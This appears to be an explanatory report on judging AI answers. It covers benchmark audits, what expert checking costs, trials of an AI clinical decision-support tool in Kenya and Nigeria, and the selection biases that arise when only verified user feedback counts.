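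A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered every question. Researchers at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Many revisions corrected a worked solution or an error in notation, so the share of questions revised (46%) isn't the share with wrong answers. Among questions that failed the first review, the auditors judged the answer wrong for 37% in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine. In engineering and the humanities, they usually couldn't tell whether the answer was wrong.

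One disputed question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text quickly and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts the draft when both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. The auditors changed this to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. An engineer who had run the test on real hardware might defend the original answer, so the question needed to specify theory or practice.

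After the corrections, AI models scored much higher on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 14% to 52%. Zhai and colleagues see this as evidence that the corrections were sound. But they had used AI models to find suspicious answers and suggest repairs, so the corrections may have moved some answers towards those that models tend to produce. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, especially if they saw the models' suggestions first.

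### Turning a preference into a check

Suppose a physician has to decide which of two answers gives the right antibiotic dose for a child with kidney disease. If the form asks only which answer is better, the physician may choose the one with clearer warnings. A check needs a criterion that an answer can fail, such as whether the dose falls within the range a current guideline gives for the child's weight and kidney function. The physician also needs to be told those two values, or two careful physicians may assume different ones.

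To answer that question, the physician needs time to open the guideline and do the calculation, because a general impression is no longer enough. Memory may be enough for a common drug, but a reviewer relying only on memory can't discover that the recommendation changed last year. A useful verdict also includes the guideline edition and the calculation. If another reviewer disagrees, the two can see whether one misread the table or they used different guidelines. If the guideline changes later, the company can find the verdicts that depended on the old one.

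A second reviewer is most useful when the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each reviewer accepts 20% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 4%. If they rely on the same outdated guideline, both may accept nearly 20%. Requiring two approvals also means that more correct answers get rejected. If each reviewer rejects 10% of correct answers, independently of the other, 19% will get at least one rejection, so somebody has to settle the disagreements.

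Zhai and colleagues' audit follows most of this procedure. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately and wrote notes. For questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and recorded their changes, and Alibaba's experts chose one team's correction or combined the two. When these experts could not settle a question, they recorded why and what kind of specialist it needed. Without an option to leave a question open, reviewers have to guess, and their guesses look like verified answers.

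Not every quality needs to be checked against a source. If a clinician says that an explanation is too technical for a frightened patient, looking up a source would add little, and that judgement may be what the developer needs. The judgement is misleading only if the developer reports it as evidence of accuracy.

### What checking costs

Expert preferences are fairly cheap to collect once the experts have agreed to take part. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), evaluators took five to ten minutes to rate ten AI responses to a conversation on seven qualities, or 30 to 60 seconds per response. Rating the responses to 1,000 conversations took 80 to 170 hours. At $150 an hour, which METR paid experienced programmers in its first trial, rating those 10,000 responses would cost $12,000 to $25,500.

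A full check costs much more than a preference. Suppose two experts each spend 30 minutes on an answer and a third spends 15 minutes comparing their findings. At $150 an hour, each answer costs $187.50. A preference that takes 127 seconds, the median in Feng and colleagues' survey, costs about $5.30 at the same rate. For 1,000 answers, full checks would cost $187,500 and preferences about $5,300. The half-hour is an assumption, since checking a simple drug dose may take five minutes and checking a mathematical proof may take a week.

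Writing good questions is expensive too. The $500,000 prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam averages $200 for each of its 2,500 questions, although many won no prize. That money did not pay for a full accuracy check, and auditors later had to redo much of that work.

Paying experts also doesn't guarantee that enough of them will take part. OpenEvidence paid its graders, but had to email about 80 physicians for each one who completed the survey. Only 620 of the 3,600 questions in the pool received at least one rating.

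A company can save money by asking two experts for quick verdicts and paying for a full check only when they disagree. If they disagree on 22.5% of answers, as physicians did in HealthBench, reviewing 1,000 answers would cost about $53,000 instead of $187,500. But the company would miss every wrong answer that both experts accepted, including those that rest on a mistake common in their profession. To estimate how many such errors it missed, it would also have to check a random sample of the answers they agreed on.

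## What happens when users, experts and patient outcomes judge the same AI tool?

Users and experts can judge a tool favorably even when a trial finds no clear benefit to patients. In Kenya, every clinician who answered a survey about a tool called AI Consult said it had improved their care, and physicians who read the clinicians' notes found fewer errors. But a trial with nearly 10,000 patients found no significant difference in patient outcomes. Most likely, the tool improved decisions modestly and the trial was too small to show whether patients benefited. A study of a similar tool in Nigeria suggests that some of the improvement may also have been in the notes rather than the care.

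### What clinicians and physicians thought

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in medicine but is not a doctor. While the officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult sends them to OpenAI's now outdated GPT-4o and shows the result as a traffic light. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the officer can choose to read, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer still makes every decision.

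*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned about half the clinicians at each clinic to use the tool, so the study compared 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it.

Thirty-six of the 57 clinicians answered an anonymous survey. All 36 said AI Consult improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. Clinicians could also rate each piece of advice as it appeared. They rated about one in eight, and 94.5% of those ratings were thumbs-up.

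A clinician can sometimes check the advice on the spot. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. She then got a yellow alert to check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened, heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart problem. Njeri says the recommendations are seldom wrong, but only about half are helpful. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that the 94.5% comes partly from clinicians who rate advice when they like it and ignore the rest.

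Penda also promoted the tool by telling each clinician how often they left a red warning unresolved and how they ranked against colleagues, and by praising those who did well. This may have improved care, but it may also have made clinicians more inclined to speak well of the tool.

The researchers gave the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits to 108 outside physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians did not know which clinicians had used AI Consult or that the study concerned an AI tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table covers the main study period, from March onwards.

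| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). This disagreement probably did not create the difference between the groups, because random mistakes by physicians who don't know which group they are rating would make the groups look more alike.

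Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, and about 38.5% answered. Of those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily produce this gap, and people who don't answer may differ from those who do. Unplanned return visits to Penda were about as common with the tool (6.0%) as without it (6.2%).

Patients' behaviour could even be misleading about the quality of advice. Among patients who physicians judged had received an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think that patients go elsewhere when they don't get a medicine they believe they need, whether or not they need it. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is only suggestive. But a company that treated not seeking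 care elsewhere as a sign of good advice might reward needless prescriptions.

OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and ten worked for Penda. The physicians did not know which group each case came from, so they could not deliberately favour the tool, but an independent test was still needed.

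### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran that test at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers, who also co-wrote the earlier study, hold stock options in Penda.

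The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit without knowing which group they were in. The assistants kept calling patients who did not pick up, and lost contact with fewer than 1% of all those enrolled.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered some other harm, such as a missed diagnosis. Two Kenyan family physicians from a panel of six reviewed each reported event and decided whether it counted as a treatment failure. The measure combines outcome feedback with an expert check, but a wrong prescription that caused no noticeable trouble would probably never have reached the panel.

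The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Its members did not know which clinicians had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

| Judge | What they judged | Adjusted odds ratio with AI Consult (95% interval) | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' outcomes, reviewed by the panel | Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | below 1 |
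| Patients' outcomes | Hospital admission or death | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) | below 1 |
| Panel, from notes | Appropriate diagnosis | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) | above 1 |
| Panel, from notes | Appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) | above 1 |
| Patients, on the day | High satisfaction | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) | above 1 |

The panel clearly preferred the decisions of clinicians who had the tool. This largely answers the worry about OpenAI's part in the earlier study, because physicians whom OpenAI had not chosen reached a similar verdict. Patients, who could not see the tool, were equally satisfied in both groups, so their satisfaction did not reflect the better diagnoses that the panel saw.

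Treatment failures were slightly more common with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%), yet the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favours the tool. The raw and adjusted results probably differ because the two groups drew their patients from different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If patients at Zimmerman are more likely to come back unwell for reasons unrelated to the tool, the AI group will look worse in the raw figures. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians.

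The confidence interval matters more than the estimate. If 20 patients in 1,000 would fail treatment without the tool, an odds ratio of 0.77 means about 15 would fail with it, and the interval runs from about 11 to 22. The trial is therefore compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or slight harm. It is also compatible with the earlier study. If treatment failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in that study, the odds ratio would be about 0.87, which is well inside the interval.

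### How many patients would be enough?

If the tool has no effect and about 100 failures are expected in each group, the two counts will still differ by 14 or more in about a third of trials by chance. A tool that prevented 13% of failures would produce an average difference of 13, so it would be hard to tell from a single trial of this size whether the tool had that effect or none.

The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

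n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the failure rates without and with the tool. 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of patients needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples that number.

Agweyu and colleagues also multiplied the total by 1.5, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and each one therefore adds less information than an unrelated patient would. They assumed that they would lose 10% of patients from the study. The table applies both allowances to a failure rate of 2%.

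| Reduction in failures | Failure rate with the tool | Total patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 7,700 |
| 25% | 1.5% | 36,000 |
| 20% | 1.6% | 58,000 |
| 13% | 1.74% | 142,000 |
| 10% | 1.8% | 244,000 |

The researchers planned for about 9,000 patients, which was enough to detect an effect only if the tool halved the failure rate. Few people would expect so large an effect from a tool that reduces treatment errors by about an eighth. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, which is close to the number needed to detect a 13% reduction. He and his colleagues cite simulations in which a trial measuring only hospital admissions and deaths, which affected 31 patients in this trial, would need more than 100,000.

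Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year could supply enough patients, but it has only a little over 100 clinical officers. The multiplier of 1.5 is based on an assumed 90 or so patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.0056 between patients of the same clinician. At that correlation, 100 clinicians cannot provide more information than 100 / 0.0056, or about 18,000, unrelated patients, however many people they treat. Detecting a 13% reduction takes about 85,000 unrelated patients. A trial of that size would therefore need around 1,600 clinicians, each seeing 90 patients.

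Expert ratings need far smaller samples because errors are much more common than failures. The reductions Korom and colleagues report imply that clinicians without the tool made a treatment error in about 57% of visits. Detecting a fall from 57% to 49% takes only about 2,000 rated visits. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) explains that measures of what clinicians do are more sensitive to differences in quality, but outcomes are of more interest in themselves.

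### Four judges in two Nigerian clinics

The Kenyan studies do not show whether the physicians who read the notes were right. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* at two private clinics in Kano. For each patient, a community health worker with a three-year diploma wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a language model and could then revise it. The researchers compared each patient's plan before and after the comments, so differences between patients or clinics cannot explain the results.

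The health workers did not treat the patients. A physician at the clinic examined each patient separately, decided on the treatment and later rated both plans without being told which one came after the AI's comments. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. For 59 patients the researchers selected, academic physicians who had not met the patients rated the two plans from the written records.

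| Judge | Basis for the judgement | Verdict on the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers | Their own experience of 642 visits | The AI helped them give better care in 95% of visits |
| On-site physicians | Their own examination of 450 patients | Plans with an error fell from 64% to 63%, which is not significant |
| Laboratory tests | Results for three conditions | No significant change in the number of cases missed |
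| Academic physicians | Written records of 59 patients | Plans with an error fell from 63% to 48% |

The health workers acted on their approval, changing prescriptions for 54% of patients and tests for 33%. But they were poor at telling useful comments from harmful ones. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 classify each recommendation by whether it would bring the plan closer to the on-site physician's. The health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would bring it closer and 34% of those that would take it further away. They also reported an AI error after only 0.5% of visits, when a report required a written explanation. In a survey at the end, 10 of 18 agreed that the AI had made errors.

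The on-site physicians did find some small improvements. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the share that lacked care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. But the revised plans contained more tests of little use. The comparison found no overall effect, and unlike the Kenyan trial, it was precise enough to rule out a large benefit. The confidence interval for the share of plans with any error runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2, which excludes the fall of about 8 points that would match the 13% reduction in treatment errors at Penda.

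The laboratory results also gave little support to the health workers' enthusiasm. The revised plans included 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more for urinary infection, and each set of extra tests found one more case. Of the 49 patients whose blood results indicated anaemia, the health workers' first plans would have tested four and the revised plans five. The revised plans also dropped 30 malaria tests. Most of these were unnecessary because it was the dry season and malaria was rare, but one would have been positive. In that case the AI had advised confirming a positive test before treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

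### Why the physicians disagreed

The on-site physicians and the academics judged different numbers of patients, so the fairest comparison uses the 59 patients both groups rated. The academics found errors in fewer of the revised plans than the original ones, a drop of 16 percentage points. The on-site physicians' drop was only 4 points, which could be due to chance. The academics also judged the revised plan to be the less harmful one much more often than the original, while the on-site physicians favored the original slightly more often. These estimates are rough because there were only 59 patients. The researchers had also selected patients for whom an on-site physician had rated the first plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different, so the results don't show how common this disagreement would be among ordinary patients.

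Much of the disagreement seems to concern high blood pressure. The AI often led health workers to do more for patients whose blood pressure was badly controlled, and the academics gave this more credit than the on-site physicians did. The academics, who had four more years of training, may have understood the long-term danger better, while the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have known that someone who came about a painful knee was unlikely to take tablets for years. Because the groups differed in both training and information, we can't tell from the study which explains the disagreement.

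The on-site physicians examined the patients but were still unreliable on some conditions. They ordered a blood test for only four of the 49 patients with signs of anaemia, no more than the health workers had. Of the 15 patients with a positive malaria result, the physicians tested nine, while the health workers' first plans covered 13. The physicians used far fewer tests overall, which may be sensible when a disease is rare. But a plan more like the physician's is not always closer to ground truth, and a physician who missed a condition would not have marked down a health worker's plan for missing it too.

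Knowing which plan was AI-assisted probably did not distort the ratings much. When the on-site physicians were willing to guess, they identified the AI-assisted plan 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They tended to rate a plan more favourably when they believed AI had helped with it, but accounting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

### Better notes or better care?

A physician reviewing a record can judge only what the clinician wrote down. Suppose two clinicians see children with the same pneumonia and prescribe the same antibiotic. One writes "cough and fever", and the other adds fast breathing and chest crackles. The reviewer may mark the first diagnosis as unsupported and the second as correct, though both children received the same care.

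Several findings suggest that this happened to some extent at Penda. The largest improvement in the 2025 study was in history and examination, the part that depends most on what the clinician records. By the end of that study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Clinicians could also clear some red warnings by adding a missing detail, and Penda ranked them partly by how many they cleared. When Korom and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade the visits, it found 21.5% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the physicians found 12.7% fewer. The researchers suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the larger effect, since a language model had also been checking the notes as clinicians wrote them.

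Agweyu and colleagues also checked specific decisions in the trial, which is a more direct test. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, antibiotic treatment was correct for 46% when clinicians worked without the tool and 42% when they had it. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 5.5% of adults without the tool and 4.7% with it. Malaria prescriptions and the care of malnourished children didn't improve significantly either. The fever comparison involved only 315 patients, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The blood-pressure comparison involved more than 5,500, and its interval rules out an increase of more than 8% in the odds of a new diagnosis. Fewer diagnoses could still mean fewer false ones, but these checks don't show the broad improvement that the panel's overall ratings suggest.

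The tool also seems to have changed some prescriptions, which better notes cannot explain. The physicians in the 2025 study recorded fewer inappropriate medicines. In the trial, spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the 4 cents that the AI cost. The researchers did not plan the spending analysis in advance, but a better-written note does not change which drugs a patient receives or how much the pharmacy spends.

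We can't tell from the Nigerian study how much of the Kenyan improvement was real. The study used a different tool, and its health workers had less medical training and knew that their plans would not affect anyone's treatment. Penda had also spent weeks adjusting its alerts and coaching its staff, and the tool's measured effect on treatment errors was only 4.3% in the first month, before the coaching began. But the academic physicians in Kano did the same kind of work as the reviewers in Kenya, and they were the only outside judges in Nigeria who saw a clear benefit, which is a good reason to treat the Kenyan ratings as an upper estimate.

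### When most patients recover anyway

Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, told the University of Birmingham that many primary-care patients have conditions that pass without much treatment, so better reasoning about their care may change their outcomes only slightly. About 60% of the patients in the trial had a fever or an infection.

The 2025 study supports him. Its physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet only 4.3% of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better after eight days. Even if all of those patients had experienced an error, the patient would have felt better after at least 12 in 13 of the visits with errors. Some of these errors were omissions, such as failing to explain when to come back, which matter only if something goes wrong. The physicians may also have applied a strict standard.

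A benefit is even harder to detect when clinicians' errors cause only some treatment failures. Suppose that errors cause a quarter of failures and the tool prevents 13% of those errors. Failures would fall by about 3%, from 2% to 1.935% of patients, and a trial would need about 2.4 million patients to detect the change. If 400,000 people visited the clinics each year, the tool would still prevent about 260 failures a year. At 4 cents per visit, the AI would cost about $16,000, or roughly $60 for each failure prevented, not counting staff time or the cost of running the system.

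Other benefits may come too late for a 14-day trial to record. The baby whose heart Njeri checked might have seemed well two weeks later even if she had diagnosed a cold and sent him home. Untreated high blood pressure can take many years to cause harm. For such conditions, a missed diagnosis can look like a success when outcomes are measured early, while a physician who reads the record may notice the mistake immediately.

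The best-supported explanation is that treatment failures were too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit. This follows from the arithmetic, whether or not the tool works. There is weaker evidence, from both countries, that experts gave higher ratings partly because the notes were better. Mild illness probably also hides some of the effect, but a benefit too small to detect cannot be distinguished from no benefit in either Kenyan study. The clinicians' approval is of little help in choosing between these explanations, because it was almost as high in Kano as in Nairobi, even though the on-site physicians and the laboratory found little improvement in Kano.

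A longer study of patients with high blood pressure could show whether the academics in Kano were right to value the extra care that the AI recommended. High blood pressure rarely goes away by itself, and a clinic can measure it cheaply. Without good treatment, far more than 2% of patients would still have it after a few months, so the study would need fewer patients than a study of treatment failure.

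## Which questions and which people drop out when only verified feedback counts?

A chatbot company usually hears only from users who choose to respond, and if it counts only verified feedback, it learns about even fewer answers. For an answer to count, it must be checkable, someone must act on it or check it, the result must become known in time, and that person must report it. Most conversations fail at least one of these conditions, and those that remain can make a model look much better or much worse than it is. Experts fill only some of the gaps, because they ask different questions from other people. On matters of taste and value, the best evidence is often what the user wants, and restricting feedback to experts removes it.

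### What people ask chatbots

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort a sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic. OpenAI has since published figures based on a million messages from adults each month. The table shows each topic's share for September 2026, from *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), and ways someone might verify each kind of answer.

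| Kind of request | Share of requests | How someone could verify an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health | 28.1% | Try it, or ask a specialist |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 21.4% | Compare a translation or summary with the original; the rest is mostly taste |
| Images and other media | 8.8% | Mostly taste |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 4.6% | Run the code or use an answer key |
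| Everything else, including looking things up and chatting | 37.1% | Look up the facts; small talk has nothing to verify |

Programming, maths and data analysis, the requests that are easiest to check, made up 13.5% of requests in July 2024, almost three times their current share. Some programmers may have moved to other tools. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the figures probably understate technical use because they leave out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent.

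How much use verified feedback covers depends on the product. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an Anthropic report in which computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations with Claude in February 2026. A company that relied on unit tests and answer keys might get verified feedback on about a third of Claude's conversations but less than a twentieth of ChatGPT's requests.

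We can't use these topics to calculate what share of questions can be checked. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that has the same title as the 2025 study, points out that OpenAI's "Seeking Information" label covers symptoms, celebrity trivia and legal questions. Anyone can look up an actor's age in seconds, but explaining a symptom may take a doctor and a blood test. Tutoring is also only partly checkable. The economist David Deming, who co-wrote the 2025 study, writes in his newsletter forklightning that it makes up 10.2% of messages. An answer key can show whether a student's equation is right, but not whether the explanation taught the student anything.

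### From a question to a report

Most chatbot companies can't see whether a user acted on an answer. Purchases are a partial exception, because they leave a record that a shop could share. But only 6.9% of ChatGPT conversations in a US panel showed an intention to buy something (Southern, 2026, *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel*). Some of those users presumably bought nothing, and a sale doesn't prove that the advice was right.

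Users rarely check an answer within the conversation either. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that an opt-in panel of Americans shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of the conversations about politics and introduced a source from elsewhere in 0.36%. Some probably checked in another browser tab, but OpenAI wouldn't know unless they came back and said so.

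When users disputed an answer about politics, 80% of the time they were mostly asserting a view they already held. A company that treated every such correction as an expert check would therefore collect mainly opinions.

Less is known about how long it takes users to find out whether advice was right. In the Rutgers data, 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law, and 53% of those, or about 4% of all conversations, concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Many of these questions have definite answers, but a tax office may take a year to reject a claim, or may never examine it. A company that wanted ratings within a month would get them for advice on recipes and printers but miss most of the tax advice.

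Even users who know the result rarely report it. The figures below cover feedback of any kind, most of which was probably not verified.

| Setting | Kind of feedback | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Google's internal coding assistant, 2025 | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Same assistant | Positive or negative wording in the next message | About 8% of turns |
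| A Meta chatbot, 2023 study | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 19% of conversations |
| A chatbot competition, 2018 study | Score requested at the end | Under 50% of conversations |
| Two public collections of chats, 2024 study | Comments in the user's own words | 45% and 49% of conversations with several turns |

The Google figures come from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a nine-week study of 372 of the company's developers. The developers had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant but used the thumbs buttons in only about 120. Occasionally a developer's next message reported an outcome, as in "Thanks, that fixed the build error." Negative remarks were about seven times as common as positive ones, perhaps because a developer whose code works has no reason to write again.

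*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that only 31% of users of Meta's chatbot ever gave a thumbs rating. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) describes a chatbot competition in which the organisers asked every user for a score, but most conversations ended without one. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found far more feedback by searching what users wrote. But that method misses conversations in which the user asked one question and left, and putting a complaint into words does not make it more likely to be correct.

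Suppose that half of 1,000 conversations contain a checkable answer, that users act on or check half of those, and that half of these users learn the result within a month. That leaves 125 conversations. If 2% of those users report the result, the rate at which Google's developers clicked a thumb rating, the company receives two or three verified reports. Only the 2% comes from data, and the other shares are guesses.

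A company with a million conversations a day would still collect 2,500 verified reports daily, enough for common questions. At that rate, a topic that comes up 200 times a year would get one report every two years, so it would usually have no score, like the games on Steam whose few reviews came from people who bought them outside Steam. The larger problem is that the people who report may have had very different results from everyone else.

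### Why the reports can mislead in either direction

Machine-learning researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, and labels are selective when someone's decision determines which outcomes are recorded. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem in machine learning in 2017, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, which they call *verification bias*. If doctors order the definitive test only for patients who already look ill, nobody learns how often a cheaper test misses the disease in the other patients.

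Bail is a standard example. If a judge releases a defendant, the court finds out whether he comes back for his trial. If the judge keeps him in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) writes this as

Y = Y* if D = 1, and Y is missing if D = 0

A model trained on the outcomes of released defendants can predict what happens to defendants whom judges considered safe to release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that this is a different question from what would happen to defendants in general.

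A chatbot user decides whether to act on an answer and whether to report the result. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and users act on 350 of the right answers and 90 of the wrong ones. Assume for simplicity that right answers always work and wrong ones always fail.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Answers that users act on | 350 | 90 | 80% |
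| Reports, if 10% of successes and 30% of failures lead to one | 35 | 27 | 56% |
| Reports, if 10% of successes and 5% of failures lead to one | 35 | 4.5 | 89% |

The users in this example have some judgement, since they act on half of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. Even if everyone who acted on an answer reported back, the company would measure an accuracy of 80% instead of the true 70%. Uneven reporting adds another error. The model looks worse than it is if angry users complain more readily than satisfied users give thanks, and better than it is if people are embarrassed by their mistakes or never notice them.

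Only the ratio of the two reporting rates matters. If failures are *k* times as likely to produce a report as successes, then

Measured accuracy = 350 / (350 + 90*k*)

This equals the true 70% only when *k* is about 1.7, and the company can't work out *k* from the reports. It would receive the same reports of 35 successes and 27 failures if users had acted on 270 wrong answers instead of 90 and reported 10% of both successes and failures. The company therefore can't tell from the reports whether it has a fairly good model and users who complain a lot, or users who follow bad advice three times as often.

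From the reports alone, the company knows only that at least 35 of its 1,000 answers were right and at least 27 were wrong, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 3.5% to 97.3%. Statisticians call this partial identification. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how to get a single estimate by adding two assumptions. One is that, among cases that look alike in the data, whether an outcome is known is unrelated to what the outcome was. The other is that every kind of case has some chance of a known outcome.

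Both assumptions are doubtful for chatbots. People harmed by bad advice may report at a different rate from people helped by good advice, even if their questions looked the same. If nobody follows a certain kind of advice, such as a suggestion to stop taking heart medication, the company will never see its results. The 2018 paper similarly objects that when experts all make the same decision in certain cases, the data contain no examples of the alternative.

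When a company compares two of its own models, the errors cancel out if users act on and report both models' answers in the same way. But suppose two models are equally accurate and one makes mistakes that are harder to notice, so that only 5% of its failures lead to a report, compared with 30% for the other. On the figures above, that model would score 89% and the other 56%, so a company that chose between them on verified reports would pick the one whose mistakes are harder to notice.

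More reports of the same kind would make these figures more precise but not more accurate. To learn the reporting rates, the company would have to follow up with users who had stayed silent. That takes persistence, since only 38.5% of Penda's patients answered the phone in its first study.

### Experts ask different questions

A company can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking experts to check answers. But if the experts rate answers to their own questions, as clinicians did to produce MedArena's 1,571 preferences, the company learns mainly about the questions experts ask.

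Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, studied 583,043 opening prompts from contributors to Scale, a company that supplies training data for AI and gives its contributors free access to chatbots for work and personal use. The researchers used a language model to assign each person to a profession based on the latest job title in their CV. People in healthcare wrote 11% of the health questions, and people in law and policy wrote 3.7% of the legal ones.

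The last column shows how much a topic's share of questions in its field would change if a company kept only the questions from professionals in that field.

| Topic | Questions from professionals in the field | New share relative to old share |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery, planning and recovery | 23.8% | 2.2 times |
| Severe psychiatric disorders | 24.2% | 2.2 times |
| Pain and discomfort | 3.5% | 0.3 times |
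| Skin conditions | 2.9% | 0.3 times |
| Sleep and fatigue | 2.5% | 0.2 times |
| Court pleadings, motions and briefs | 16.6% | 4.4 times |
| Citizenship, visas and border control | 1.5% | 0.4 times |

Most people who ask a chatbot what a rash is or which immigration form to file can't judge the answer, because doctors and immigration lawyers don't need to ask. Professionals' questions were also harder. Gu and colleagues classed 61% of medical professionals' questions in their field, and 51% of legal professionals', as highly difficult. A model could do well on these questions and still miss the warning signs in a layperson's vague account of chest pain.

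Scale's contributors are not typical chatbot users and probably include a higher share of health professionals than the public does. Among more typical users, professionals would supply even fewer of the questions. The company can avoid much of this loss by giving experts other people's questions to check, but the experts may then lack details that the users left out, as HealthBench's physicians sometimes did.

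Experts also prefer different models. LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, has a separate expert ranking that includes only the hardest prompts from expert users, according to its *Studying the Frontier*. A guide by Local AI Master puts these at 5.5% of prompts, so a company that used only this ranking would ignore about 19 in every 20. Arena, as the site is now called, describes them as prompts "created by expert contributors", but that description doesn't explain how it identifies experts or whether they check the answers.

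In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, both now outdated, scored 1,460 and 1,465 in the general ranking, but 1,545 and 1,440 in the expert ranking. By the usual formula for such scores, Claude would beat Grok in about 49% of general contests and 65% of expert ones, excluding ties. Across 139 models, those that reason at length before answering tended to do better with experts than with general users, while the rest tended to do slightly worse.

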